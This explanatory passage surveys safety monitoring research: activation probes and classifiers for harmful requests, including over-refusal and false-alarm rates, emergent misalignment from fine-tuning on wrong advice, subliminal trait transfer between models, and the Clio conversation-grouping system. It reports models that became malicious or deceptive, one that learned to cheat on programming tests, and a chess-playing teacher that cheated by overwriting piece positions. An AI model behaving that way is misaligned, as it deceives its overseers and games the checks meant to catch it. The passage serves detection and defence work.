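A toy example shows how this produces both errors. Suppose an activation has only two numbers. The first is 3 if a prompt has a certain form and 0 otherwise, and the second is 1 if the prompt is harmful and 0 otherwise. If every harmful training prompt has the form and no harmless one does, the two groups lie at (3, 1) and (0, 0). A common way to build a probe is to use the difference between the groups' averages as the weights:

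score = 3 × form + 1 × harm

Harmful training prompts score 10 and harmless ones score 0, so a threshold of 5 separates them. But the probe wrongly flags a harmless prompt that has the same form as the harmful training prompts, (3, 0), which scores 9, and misses a harmful prompt without that form, (0, 1), which scores 1.

Now suppose the activations stay the same but the training set contains all four combinations in equal numbers. The average harmful prompt is (1.5, 1) and the average harmless one is (1.5, 0). Their difference is (0, 1), so the probe ignores form and classifies all four correctly.

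### Probes trained on closer comparisons

XSTest comes close to such a balanced set, because each unsafe type of prompt uses the same alarming words as a safe type. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained probes on it for four models and tested them on types of prompt left out of the training. The activations clearly helped. The probes' AUCs ranged from 0.88 to 0.93, while the best text-only classifier, which counted short sequences of letters, reached 0.73.

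The advantage shrank on another benchmark, OR-Bench, where the probes scored 0.67 to 0.84 and the text classifier scored 0.64. At their default threshold, the probes flagged at most 3% of ordinary instructions but 29% to 42% of harmless prompts that sounded harmful. Some of these apparent mistakes may be errors in the labels, which came from the benchmark's own moderation process. A threshold that caught 90% of XSTest's unsafe prompts caught only 19% to 34% of OR-Bench's toxic ones.

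Schwarz (2026), in *The Entanglement Wall*, used a stricter comparison. Language models wrote pairs of requests on the same topic and in a similar form, one asking for harmful help and the other for legitimate work, and Schwarz checked each pair by hand. For example, analysing a malicious program after an attack and adapting it for a new attack involve much the same vocabulary. These are the results on the main set of 70 pairs:

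| How the probes learned | Harmful requests caught | Harmless twins blocked |
|---|---|---|
| AdvBench and Alpaca, difference of averages | 94–100% | 69–99% |
| AdvBench and Alpaca, other classifiers | 20–67% | 0–21% |
| A broader collection with 43 hand-checked categories | 87–97% | 13–26% |

The probes in the first row flagged at most 1.2% of XSTest's safe prompts, far below the 40% to 80% that Wang and colleagues reported. Error rates on XSTest evidently depend on a probe's training and threshold, and a low rate on that dataset doesn't guarantee a low rate elsewhere.

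Those probes scored the harmful request higher than its harmless twin in 83% to 93% of pairs. But harmless requests in some pairs scored higher than harmful requests in others, so no single threshold worked well. The probes in the third row did much better, although their training differed in several ways, including how they combined activations.

Probes trained directly on the matched pairs reached AUCs of 0.98 or more on held-out pairs, which is good evidence that the activations contain the distinction. But classifiers that counted words or letter sequences reached about 0.95 when trained on the same pairs, and adding activations to text-based features did not clearly improve the results. The pairs were written by language models, and their wording apparently contained clues to the distinction.

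Word and letter counts were much less useful when the training data was broad. Classifiers trained on these counts from AdvBench and Alpaca had AUCs of only 0.54 to 0.57 on the pairs, compared with 0.70 to 0.86 for the first set of probes. *Latent Safety Probes* (2026) found a similar gap on data from another source, with AUCs of 0.87 to 0.89 for probes and 0.61 for word counts.

A larger comparison is less favourable to probes. In *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026) tested 15 models on requests reworded to make harmful ones look harmless or the reverse. They trained probes on 2,000 prompts of each kind, including harmless requests that sound harmful. The probes' typical AUC was 0.81, compared with 0.79 for a similar classifier using ordinary sentence embeddings and 0.75 for word counts.

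Mishra and colleagues also compared the probes with the models' own refusals. The typical model refused about 5% of the harmless requests and 32% of the harmful ones. A probe set to give the same number of false alarms also caught about 32% of the harmful requests. The embedding classifier caught 33%, and Llama Guard 3, a language model trained to judge safety, caught 40%.

These probes used the activation at the end of the user's request. Another probe, which used the activation just before the model's reply, caught 44%. But its scores closely followed each model's decision to refuse, so it would offer little protection when a model had no tendency to refuse. Part of its lead also came from refusals that the test had counted as answers because they contained none of the expected phrases.

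Wang and colleagues were right that accuracy on familiar data gives false confidence, but probes can learn more than the patterns Wang's team found. It remains doubtful whether a probe detects much more than a classifier that needs little compute, when both have the same text and equally good training data, though this seems to vary with the test.

### Probes in commercial systems

AUC is a poor guide to whether a probe is usable in a public chatbot. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) points out that blocking too many conversations makes a service unusable. In *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (2026), a probe on a very small Qwen model had an AUC of 0.975 but caught only 65% of harmful prompts at a false positive rate of 1%. If one prompt in a thousand were harmful, only about 6% of the prompts it flagged would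 be harmful.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, first used separate language models as classifiers to check conversations for attempts to get help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. According to Anthropic's *Next Generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the first version added 23.7% to computing costs and 0.38 percentage points to the refusal rate on harmless queries.

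The newer system, which Cunningham, Wei and colleagues describe, starts with a probe that scores every exchange while the model is writing. If the score passes a threshold, a classifier based on the small model Claude Haiku 4.5 scores the exchange as well. The system then combines the two:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

Anthropic ran the system on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in December 2025, in a trial that recorded its decisions without acting on them. Out of a million exchanges, the probe would send about 55,000 to the second classifier, and the system would refuse about 500, or 0.05%. The system requires about 1% more computation.

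The 0.05% includes correct refusals, so the system wrongly refuses at most about 0.05% of harmless traffic. The improvement over the first version may be smaller than it looks. Cunningham and colleagues compare the new rate with the published 0.38%, but their table of all the systems lists 0.073% for the earlier generation.

Google DeepMind built probes for its Gemini models to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, compare them with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a language model that they instructed to judge the same requests:

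| Error | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary coding requests wrongly flagged | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Harmless security questions wrongly flagged | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Short attack requests missed | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Attacks over several turns missed | 26.3% | 13.5% |

Flash, a language model, has the lowest overall error in Kramár and colleagues' main table, 2.04% against 2.64% for the selected probe, although they write that their probes outperform language models. The overall error weights a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack and 25 times as heavily as a false alarm on a harmless security question. The probe cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as Flash. Letting the probe decide clear cases and passing the other requests, about 8%, to Flash gave a lower error than using either alone.

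### What the companies did differently in training

The companies' training data made it harder for a probe to succeed by recognizing how a prompt was written instead of what it asked for. *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* describes an earlier Anthropic experiment by Cunningham, Peng and colleagues that used about 70,000 prompts, half of them harmless and half attempts to get information about making biological weapons. Claude models wrote both halves from a list of permitted and forbidden content, so style was a less useful clue than it would be with AdvBench and Alpaca. The researchers then varied the prompts' language and format.

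For Google's training data, cybersecurity experts selected and labelled both attack requests and real, harmless questions that resembled them, such as how hackers carried out the 2017 breach at the credit agency Equifax. The data also included ordinary user traffic. This approach resembles Dixon and colleagues' remedy for identity words, and covers the kinds of harmless request that a deployed probe will receive most often.

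Each of the companies' probes also looked for only one group of dangers, while "harmful" in AdvBench or HarmBench covers everything from fraud to violence. This narrower task presumably makes it easier to collect examples near the boundary.

Anthropic's probe had to handle another difficulty, because a label applies to a whole exchange while the probe scores each token. A harmful exchange may begin with a polite greeting, and training shouldn't teach the probe that greetings are dangerous. Cunningham and colleagues average the scores over 16 tokens, then give each position t a weight that depends on its average score z_t:

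weight of position t = e^(z_t) / (sum of e^z over all positions)

If three positions score −2, 0 and 2, their weights are about 0.02, 0.12 and 0.87. Training therefore concentrates on the part that looks most harmful, and a harmless opening has little influence. If the exchange is harmless, the same weighting heavily penalises a confident false alarm. Removing either the averaging or the weighting made the probe worse.

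The companies' results don't isolate the effect of training data, because probe design mattered too. In Google's tests, a simple probe that averaged over all tokens missed 99% of attack requests in very long prompts, where a few harmful sentences hardly change the average. The selected probe used the highest-scoring stretch of text instead and missed 3%, although neither probe was trained on long prompts.

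### False alarms on dangerous subjects

A system can have a low refusal rate across all traffic and still refuse a large share of requests from people who work on sensitive subjects. If one harmless exchange in 2,000 were a difficult chemistry question, blocking all of them would add only 0.05 percentage points to the overall refusal rate.

Anthropic's first classifiers showed signs of this problem. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that they wrongly flagged 1.5% of chemistry questions from MMLU, a general knowledge test, but 26% of those from GPQA, a test written to challenge experts. Larger classifiers made fewer such mistakes at the same level of protection, so the problem was probably due in part to the classifiers' limited ability. Cunningham and colleagues also found that their probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did. A second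 classifier checks the requests the probe flags, which prevents many of these mistakes from leading to refusals.

OpenAI uses a subject classifier for the first stage. Cunningham and colleagues quote its description of a fast model that "determines whether or not the content is related to biology". A slower model then evaluates the content it flags. According to NeuralTrust, an AI security company, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 has a similar arrangement for biology and cybersecurity, as well as classifiers on the model's activations that can pause a reply while another check determines whether to block it. A flag at the first stage only adds some computation, so the classifier can pass every biology question to the second stage without denying anyone an answer.

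Even the second stage may lack the information it needs. A security engineer with permission to test a company's network and an intruder could send exactly the same request. The model's activations would then be identical, so no probe could tell the two requests apart, however good its training data. Schwarz suggests that systems also use verified evidence of a user's role and authorisation, with human review as a further safeguard.

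## Training data that passes a check of its subject

Developers increasingly train language models on text that other models have written. A company building a medical chatbot might have one model write thousands of questions and answers about health, then use them to fine-tune (further train) another model. A mistake in this training data can affect more people than a mistake in a single chatbot answer, because it can affect everyone who uses the resulting model.

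A subject classifier could confirm that all the training text is about health, but text that passes this check can still produce a harmful model. In some experiments the text contained bad advice, which a knowledgeable reader could have caught. In others it contained only numbers or accurate paraphrases, and even a reader who understood every word would have found nothing to remove.

### Wrong advice in eight subjects

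In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on insecure computer code and found that it also became malicious in conversations unrelated to code, which they called emergent misalignment. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) tested whether bad advice has the same effect. The researchers had GPT-4o write 6,000 user questions in each of eight subjects: health, law, education, careers, personal finance, car maintenance, mathematics and science. For each question, it also wrote a correct answer, an obviously wrong one and a subtly wrong one. The obviously wrong answers were often cartoonish, such as telling someone never to see a doctor. The subtly wrong ones had more technical detail and less obvious mistakes.

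The researchers fine-tuned separate copies of GPT-4o on each set of answers and gave them 44 test prompts, such as a request for quick ways to make money. A copy trained on wrong advice about car maintenance suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting money. The researchers counted a response as misaligned only if it showed an intent to harm or control people, or promoted illegal or unethical acts. The wrong answers in every subject made the model broadly misaligned by that standard, and the correct answers did not.

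Subtly wrong answers produced slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong ones. Part of this difference may come from the scoring, because the grading program counted absurd or satirical responses as incoherent rather than misaligned, and models trained on cartoonish advice gave more of them. Still, the result shows that training data can cause misalignment without looking outrageous.

A subject label can't separate the three sets, because all three contain answers to the same questions. A health dataset with all 18,000 answers would pass a subject check, although two-thirds of them would be wrong. When the researchers mixed correct and subtly wrong health advice, misalignment appeared once a quarter of the answers were wrong. With code, it appeared only once three-quarters were wrong.

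The subject of the training data is also a poor guide to where misalignment will appear. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) trained models on each of 12 kinds of bad response, which combined three subjects (medicine, finance and sport) with four tasks (advice, tutoring, critique and summarising). Misalignment spread more strongly to prompts with the same task than to prompts with the same subject. A model trained on bad medical tutoring would therefore tend to behave worse when tutoring about sport than when summarising a medical text. A developer who tested it only on medical summaries could miss most of the problem.

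### Comparing a model before and after training

OpenAI's researchers wanted to know what had changed inside the misaligned models. They used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that learns to rewrite each of a model's activations as a sum of a few directions from a very large set:

activation ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + f_n d_n

Each dᵢ is a fixed direction, called a feature, and fᵢ is how strongly that feature is active. For any one token, nearly all the fᵢ are 0. Unlike a supervised probe, a sparse autoencoder finds its features without labelled examples. People then work out what a feature stands for by reading the texts that activate it most.

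The team's autoencoder had 2.1 million features for the middle layer of GPT-4o. For each one, they calculated:

change in feature i = average fᵢ after fine-tuning − average fᵢ before fine-tuning

The averages cover the 44 test prompts. The researchers took the 1,000 features that had risen most and tested each by steering, which means adding a multiple of the feature's direction to the activations while the model writes. They kept the ten that worked best. Adding one of these directions made ordinary GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it made the fine-tuned models better behaved.

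The feature with the strongest effect ranked tenth by increase. It activated most on toxic speech by morally questionable characters, so the researchers named it the "toxic persona" feature. They suggest that GPT-4o learned to imitate many kinds of character from its original training text, and that fine-tuning on bad advice strengthens the characters who would give such advice and who also do other bad things.

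Feature 10 rose more in every misaligned model than in any aligned one, so a single threshold separated the two groups. The ranking came from models trained on obviously wrong advice and insecure code. The models trained on subtly wrong advice were therefore a partial test on new cases, but a fairly easy one, because their training data covered the same subjects and came from the same process.

This method also relies on placement, but it places a whole model instead of a single answer, and it uses internal features instead of subjects as coordinates. A high value of feature 10 doesn't show which piece of health advice is wrong, or that any is. The method works because it separates models by something that a subject label ignores. It also distinguishes the two kinds of wrong answer, because obviously wrong advice tended to activate features for sarcasm, while subtly wrong advice tended to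 activate one for understatement.

But finding the right feature took a good deal of judgement. The researchers already knew which models were misaligned and had prompts that revealed the misalignment. In a harder test, they ignored those prompts and looked only at which features had changed on the fine-tuning data. The toxic persona feature and three sarcasm features were still among the top 100. This narrowed the search from 2.1 million features to 100, but a person would have to read about each of the 100 and recognise which ones were worrying.

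The feature might also serve as an early warning. It rose substantially when only 5% of the training data was bad, although the models still scored 0% on the misalignment test. It also rose in a version of GPT-4o that had learned to cheat on programming tests. That model scored 0% too, but other tests found that it had become more deceptive, so the warning was justified. A developer would have a harder time deciding what to do about the models trained on 5% bad data, which may have been about to go wrong or may have been harmless. More training is an easy precaution in doubtful cases, because fewer than 200 examples of secure code suppressed the misalignment caused by insecure code.

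### Finding the examples responsible

A raised feature shows that something in the training data had a bad effect, but not which examples to remove. Deleting each example in turn and retraining the model would answer this, at an enormous cost in computing. Researchers instead estimate an example's influence from gradients. The gradient for an example gives the direction in which training on it pushes the model's weights, and a simple estimate compares two such directions:

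influence of an example ≈ cos(push from the example, push towards harmful responses)

This is the same cosine that compares embeddings, but here it compares effects on the model instead of texts.

*The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026) tested this estimate and a more elaborate one on OpenAI's bad-advice data, using the open model OLMo 3 7B. A model trained on wrong career advice gave misaligned responses about 45% of the time. Removing a random fifth of the examples barely changed this. Removing the fifth with the most influence reduced it to about 40%, while removing the fifth with the least raised it to almost 55%.

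The improvement is small because the other four-fifths were still bad advice, and even the least influential examples were harmful in large enough numbers. But examples could differ widely in their effect. Training on one selected 5% of the data produced a misalignment rate of up to 60%, while training on another 5% produced only 20%.

A program that reads the answers finds bad advice better than influence scores do. In a dataset that was half good advice and half bad, the safety classifier WildGuard separated the two with an AUC of 0.9998, compared with 0.917 for the influence scores. WildGuard is a language model that processes both question and answer, so it is much closer to a competent reader than a subject classifier is. It might do less well on mistakes that only a specialist would notice, but a developer who had screened this dataset with it could have removed nearly all the bad advice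 before training.

Influence scores instead measure how much each training example affects the model. In *Concept Influence*, Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) measured influence on an internal direction for a trait such as "evil", and checked the rankings by retraining models without the highest-scoring examples. They also tried a shortcut that only measures how far an example's activation points in the "evil" direction. It was about 20 times as fast and worked well on bad medical advice and extreme opinions, but it sometimes failed entirely on a set of mathematics problems with mistakes in the solutions. That makes sense, since an arithmetic error doesn't look evil, even though training on such errors can make a model worse. The full method, which estimates what training on an example would do, was more reliable.

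The shortcut did well on ordinary data. Training on a public collection of human-written conversations raised a model's score for following instructions from 38 to 67, but also raised its "evil" score from about 0.5 to 2.3 on a scale of 0 to 100. When the model was trained on only the 5% of conversations that the shortcut rated safest, it also scored 67 for following instructions, and its "evil" score rose only to 0.8.

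### Traits learned from numbers

All the harm so far came from text whose content was wrong. Also in 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues reported that a model can acquire another model's traits from text with no visible connection to those traits, which they called subliminal learning. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical experiment. A "teacher" model receives an instruction saying it loves owls. It then gets a few numbers, such as 192, 437 and 362, and has to continue the sequence with up to ten more. A filter discards any reply that contains anything except numbers in the right format. A "student" model then trains on the remaining numbers. The student starts as a copy of the same base model and never receives the instruction about owls.

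*You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026) reports that Cloud's student models then picked owls as their favourite animal 48 percentage points more often than before. Number sequences from teachers that had become broadly malicious through fine-tuning likewise made their students malicious, even after the researchers had removed numbers with negative associations.

Some of Cloud's original team have since shown that more complicated behaviour can spread. In *Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026), a teacher cheated at computer chess, for example by overwriting the position of the pieces. Students trained on its number sequences tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model. These students also learned from the teacher's probabilities for possible next tokens, which gave them more information than the text alone.

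A theorem by Cloud and colleagues helps to explain these results. If a student and a teacher share a starting point, then one small enough training step on anything the teacher writes moves the student's weights towards the teacher's. A toy model with two weights, w₁ and w₂, shows how this can transfer a trait. Suppose its liking for owls is w₁ and its answer to a number question is w₁ + w₂. The teacher is a copy with w₁ raised from 0 to 1:

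| | Weights | Liking for owls | Number answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| Student before training | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| Student after training | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.5 | 1 |

Both weights affect the number answer equally, so training raises both by the same amount. The student now gives the teacher's number and also has half the teacher's preference for owls, even though no training example mentioned owls. In a student with a different starting point, the preference for owls might depend on w₁ − w₂ instead. The same training would then leave the preference at 0.5 − 0.5 = 0.

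The theorem doesn't directly cover a teacher that gets its trait from an instruction, because that teacher has the same weights as the student. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) argues that such an instruction works much like adding a fixed direction to the model's activations, and that the student learns to produce this direction without the instruction.

The numbers must carry the signal in some form, and in small models that form can be surprisingly crude. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, counted how often each number came first in a biased teacher's replies, then made new sequences by drawing numbers at random with those frequencies. In three versions of Pythia, a family of small open models, these random sequences produced 40% to 92% of the original effect. In another family, OLMo, they produced only 5% to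 36%. Earlier studies of larger chat models found that shuffling the numbers removed most of the effect, so order seems to matter more in those models.

The effect also depends on how the student trains. Feng and colleagues trained students on 25,800 sequences from a teacher that loved cats. The students named cats as their favourite animal 3% of the time when training could change all their weights, and 87% of the time when it changed only a very small add-on to the model, a common money-saving method called LoRA. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) had concluded that the effect existed only because of LoRA. That now looks wrong, since Tang and colleagues found the effect without LoRA in a small model, and Feng and colleagues found that it mainly requires far more data when training changes all the weights.

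### Faithful paraphrases

A reader might distrust number sequences because they mean so little, so Gisler and colleagues tested ordinary sentences whose meaning was fixed in advance. They told GPT-4.1 nano that it loved a certain animal, then had it write paraphrases of 1,000 sentences unrelated to animals, such as one about how microscopes magnify objects. A language model scored each paraphrase for faithfulness from 0 to 1, and they discarded any that scored 0.95 or less. They also removed paraphrases containing words connected with the animal. They then trained another copy of GPT-4.1 nano on 10,000 of the remaining paraphrases.

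In a further test, the original sentences insulted the animal. One described dolphins as "vicious bullies who terrorize other sea-creatures", and the teacher had to paraphrase it faithfully despite its instruction to love dolphins. The table gives the increase in how often students named the animal as their favourite, compared with students trained on paraphrases from a teacher with no such instruction:

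| Animal | Unrelated sentences | Insulting sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Dolphin | +19.1 points | +18.1 points |
| Eagle | +11.1 points | +12.8 points |
| Owl | +3.6 points (could be chance) | not tested |
| Elephant | +2.6 points | not tested |
| Wolf | +2.1 points | not tested |

Only two of the five animals showed a strong effect, and nobody knows whether more serious traits would spread through paraphrases in the same way. No person checked the paraphrases systematically, but a second, newer language model reviewed thousands of them and rejected only about 1% to 2%. The researchers also looked for telltale words and found "wave" five times in the dolphin-loving teacher's paraphrases and once in the neutral teacher's, and each use suited its sentence.

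If bad health advice passes a weak subject check, someone competent can catch it by reading the answers. But here, two language models had already read the paraphrases and judged, apparently correctly, that they kept the meaning of the originals. Reading the insulting sentences is misleading, because anyone asked to predict the effect of 10,000 unkind remarks about dolphins would probably guess that the student would like dolphins less. Understanding a text is therefore not always enough to judge whether it is safe to train on. The signal presumably lies in slight preferences for some wordings over others, which no single sentence reveals.

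Reading the data does work in some similar cases. In an experiment called phantom transfer, a teacher model with a preference, such as for the United Kingdom, answered everyday requests, and filters removed the answers that mentioned it. Feng and colleagues report that people and language models could often still find subtle traces of the preference by reading the remaining answers.

### How much depends on a shared base model

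If subliminal learning required a shared base model, a developer could avoid the problem by choosing a teacher from a different model family. Cloud and colleagues found that a liking for owls did not transfer from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* likewise found that a liking for cats, dogs or tigers did not transfer between OLMo and Qwen models in either direction.

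Tang and colleagues looked for weaker effects by training thousands of students under different settings. They counted how many ended up with a stronger preference than every student in a control group:

| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Typical gain among those |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, training data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 points |
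| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| One Pythia and one OLMo model | 14% | 2.5 points |

Traits do transfer between different models, but usually weakly when the student learns only from numbers. The gap disappeared when students learned from the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token, a common way of training small models from large ones. A preference for bears then transferred in 26 of 30 pairs of different models. Much of that signal is easier to explain, because the probabilities included those for animal names, and removing the names from the calculation sharply reduced the effect.

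Most of these models were tiny by current standards, so the figures may not hold for leading models. A company that trains each new model on text from its predecessor may be at greater risk if the two share a base model.

### Detecting a trait that nobody can read in the data

Since influence scores don't depend on what a text means, they might work where reading the data fails. Weckbecker, Jena and colleagues (2026) tested them on number sequences in *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?* and found them unreliable. With one Qwen model, removing the highest-scoring sequences greatly weakened a liking for dogs but had much less effect on a liking for elephants. Scoring single tokens worked better than scoring whole sequences, probably because the signal is concentrated in a few tokens scattered across many examples.

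An October 2026 method called STIFLE examines changes in a model's weights instead of the data. It comes from Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Defence Against the Dark Arts of Distillation*, and doesn't require anyone to know what the trait is. A suspect teacher produces several datasets for different tasks, and each one trains a fresh copy of the same base model. The useful skills in the datasets differ from task to task, but the trait should push every copy's weights in the same direction by about the same amount. STIFLE looks for the most consistent direction:

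estimated trait direction = S⁻¹ × average change in weights

S records how the changes vary between datasets. When directions vary independently, multiplying by S⁻¹ amounts to dividing the average change along each direction by its variance. An invented example with four datasets shows the effect:

| Direction | Change from each dataset | Average | Variance | Average ÷ variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
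| Trait | 0.9, 1.1, 0.9, 1.1 | 1 | 0.01 | 100 |
| Skill | 2, 2, 6, 6 | 4 | 4 | 1 |

The average change is mostly skill, but dividing by the variance leaves almost pure trait.

Egan and colleagues tested the method on Qwen2.5-7B with ten tasks, including number sequences, lists of minerals and news summaries. Removing the estimated direction from a student's weights eliminated its preference for the teacher's animal and barely changed its performance on the task. When they moved the weights far along that direction, the student began to mention the animal when answering unrelated questions, such as one about the capital of France. Someone who didn't know what to look for could then identify the trait by reading the answers.

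STIFLE also relies on placement, because it finds the trait by its position among possible weight changes and never uses the meaning of the training text. Understanding is needed only at the end, when someone reads the exaggerated answers. Egan and colleagues call it a screening procedure because it always returns some direction, even when the teacher has no hidden trait. They tested only animal preferences in one model, and every teacher expressed its preference in all ten tasks. A trait that appears only after a trigger, such as a particular name in the prompt, might not leave a consistent enough trace. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) instead searches for an instruction that would explain the dataset, such as one to love a certain animal.

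Inspecting the data may become less useful as training methods change. In one method that Askin and colleagues tested, the student writes its own answers to harmless prompts and the teacher only supplies the probability it would have given to each token, so there is no text from the teacher to inspect. A misaligned teacher still made the student misaligned, and more so than training on the teacher's text did.

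Gisler and colleagues suggest keeping records of which model produced which data, and testing that model's behaviour directly. Such tests need to be broad. In *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (Zhao and Zhong, 2026), students often moved most towards something related to the teacher's trait rather than the trait itself. For example, a teacher that preferred emerald could raise a student's preference for green more than its preference for emerald. In 75.3% of 900 comparisons, some other trait gained more than the teacher's own. A developer who tested a student only for the exact trait of a suspect teacher could therefore underestimate how much the student had changed.

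## Sorting conversations by subject to find misuse

In the subliminal-learning experiments, no single training example revealed the teacher's trait. Some misuse of chatbots is similar. One request for search keywords about garden furniture is ordinary, but the same request from hundreds of accounts may come from a spam operation. Someone who read each conversation separately would find nothing wrong, however well they understood it.

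Sorting a large number of conversations by subject can reveal such a pattern. In December 2024, Anthropic described a system called Clio that groups many users' conversations with Claude so that staff can decide which groups to investigate. Semantic entropy also relies on grouping, but it groups several answers to one question.

### How Clio groups conversations

In *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024), a small language model, Claude 3 Haiku, first reads each conversation and answers a question about it, such as what the user wants, in at most two sentences. It is instructed to leave out names and other identifying details, but to be specific about anything harmful. A version of the embedding model MPNet then turns each answer into 768 numbers.

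Next, k-means divides the embeddings into k groups. It starts with k centres, assigns each embedding to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its group, and repeats. Suppose four summaries have embeddings at 1, 2, 9 and 10 on a line, and the starting centres are 1 and 2. The first groups are {1} and {2, 9, 10}, so the centres move to 1 and 7. The next groups are {1, 2} and {9, 10}, and further rounds don't change them. Every conversation ends up in a group, even if it resembles no other conversation.

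A larger model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, reads 50 summaries from inside each group and 50 from just outside it, then names the group. Claude also arranges the groups in a hierarchy, so staff can start with a few dozen broad subjects and work down to thousands of narrow ones.

When Anthropic uses Clio for research, it drops groups with too few accounts or conversations, and a model removes any group whose description contains private information. In a test on 5,000 conversations, about 10% of the raw conversations contained private information, compared with 1.5% of the summaries and none of the final group descriptions. These protections can still fail. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) extracted medical details from invented chats in a local copy of the system.

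In safety investigations, Anthropic switches off the minimum group sizes and the final privacy check. A small number of authorised staff can then trace a group back to individual accounts.

Tamkin and colleagues estimate that processing 100,000 conversations with Clio costs $48.81, of which $45 pays for the summaries. Clio sorts these summaries by position, but a language model has to read every conversation to write them.

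### How accurately it sorts

To test Clio, Anthropic had Claude write 19,476 conversations on 20 known subjects in 15 languages. Clio summarised and grouped them without being given the subjects, then matched each group to one of the 20. It put 94% of the conversations under the right subject, compared with 5% for guessing.

On a similar set covering 18 harmful subjects, accuracy fell to 84%. Tamkin and colleagues think this was partly because Claude was evasive about harmful material, both when it wrote the conversations and when it sorted them. Some of the subjects also overlapped, such as conspiracy theories and fake health treatments.

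The 84% is not the share of misuse that Clio would detect. A conversation about a fake cure that is sorted under conspiracy theories counts as an error, but a reviewer might still notice it there. But the test averaged about 1,000 conversations per subject, so it can't show how well Clio would handle a kind of misuse that occurs only five times.

Staff also compared 200 real conversations with their summaries and judged 96% of the summaries accurate. The main fault was that summaries of long conversations sometimes left out one of several requests. In those cases the model usually kept the more harmful requests, so the omissions were less likely to hide misuse.

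### Misuse across many accounts

Anthropic's announcement, *Clio* (2024), describes a case from late September 2024. Clio found a large group of conversations in which many accounts asked for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules, but staff investigated the accounts, concluded that they were working together, and removed them.

In another case, many accounts used the same complicated prompt to get Claude to engage in sexual role-play. Anthropic doesn't usually remove an account for one such violation, but it removed these accounts because they were coordinated. Clio also flagged heavy traffic from several accounts that turned out to be reselling access to Claude.

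The keyword case is unusual because grouping requests reveals more than judging the content of each one. If an honest marketer and a spam network send identical requests, even a reader who understands each request perfectly can't tell them apart. The evidence is the number of similar requests and which accounts sent them, and grouping makes that visible. Tamkin and colleagues add that a simple search for matching text would have missed several of the cases.

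Grouping also saves reviewers a lot of reading. Suppose 2,000 of a million conversations come from a spam network. A reviewer who reads 500 at random will find about one of them. If the network's conversations make up 80% of one group, a random 500 from that group will include about 400. This is a much larger version of the benefit in the medicine example, where a flag raised the chance of harm from 1% to 5%.

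Embeddings can place opposites such as "hot" and "cold" near each other, so a request to write a phishing email might land in the same group as a request for help recognising one. A program that blocked the whole group would also block people trying to protect themselves. But Anthropic says it takes no automatic action based only on Clio's groups, so a badly mixed group mainly wastes reviewers' time.

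### Categories that nobody had listed

A classifier can detect only the kinds of harm its developers had in mind, but conversations can be grouped by subject without listing harms in advance. In October 2024, Anthropic released a version of Claude that could operate a computer. To look for problems its tests had missed, it ran Clio on conversations that used this ability.

Before the 2024 US elections, Claude picked out conversations related to American politics, and Clio then grouped them. Many groups were harmless, such as explanations of how the political system works. Others led to closer review and sometimes to account removals, mostly for writing campaign material and other campaigning, which Anthropic prohibits.

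Clio also exposed faults in Anthropic's other safety tools. Claude rated each of 500,000 conversations from 1 to 5 for how concerning it was. Staff compared each group's average rating with the share of its conversations that the company's safety classifiers had flagged. The two measures generally agreed, with a correlation of 0.71, and the groups where they disagreed were useful for finding the faults.

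The classifiers flagged many conversations in some harmless groups. One group contained requests for help with CVs, which may have been flagged because CVs are full of personal details. Another contained combat statistics for characters in the game Dungeons & Dragons. The classifiers also often missed requests to translate sexually explicit text.

Much of this work relied on a language model's judgement of content. On 200 conversations, its ratings had a rank correlation of 0.84 with people's. Grouping the disagreements let people act on them, because developers can see what to fix from a group of wrongly flagged character sheets, whereas a single one looks like an accident.

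### What companies have published since

Clio's basic method was not new. *Urania* (2025) notes that in 2023 researchers had grouped public chatbot conversations by their embeddings and used language models to describe the groups. Several AI companies now have systems for analysing large numbers of conversations, and Annamalai and colleagues list studies of education, health and the economy that used them.

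Anthropic has renamed Clio "Anthropic Insights". In 2026, it let research groups at Stanford, Oxford and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, each use the tool to study about 250,000 conversations. The Stanford group found that in over half of the conversations, people gave Claude work that affects others or is hard to undo. Some groups also revealed violations of Anthropic's rules. The company passes such results to its safeguards team, so a study of ordinary use can also produce leads on misuse.

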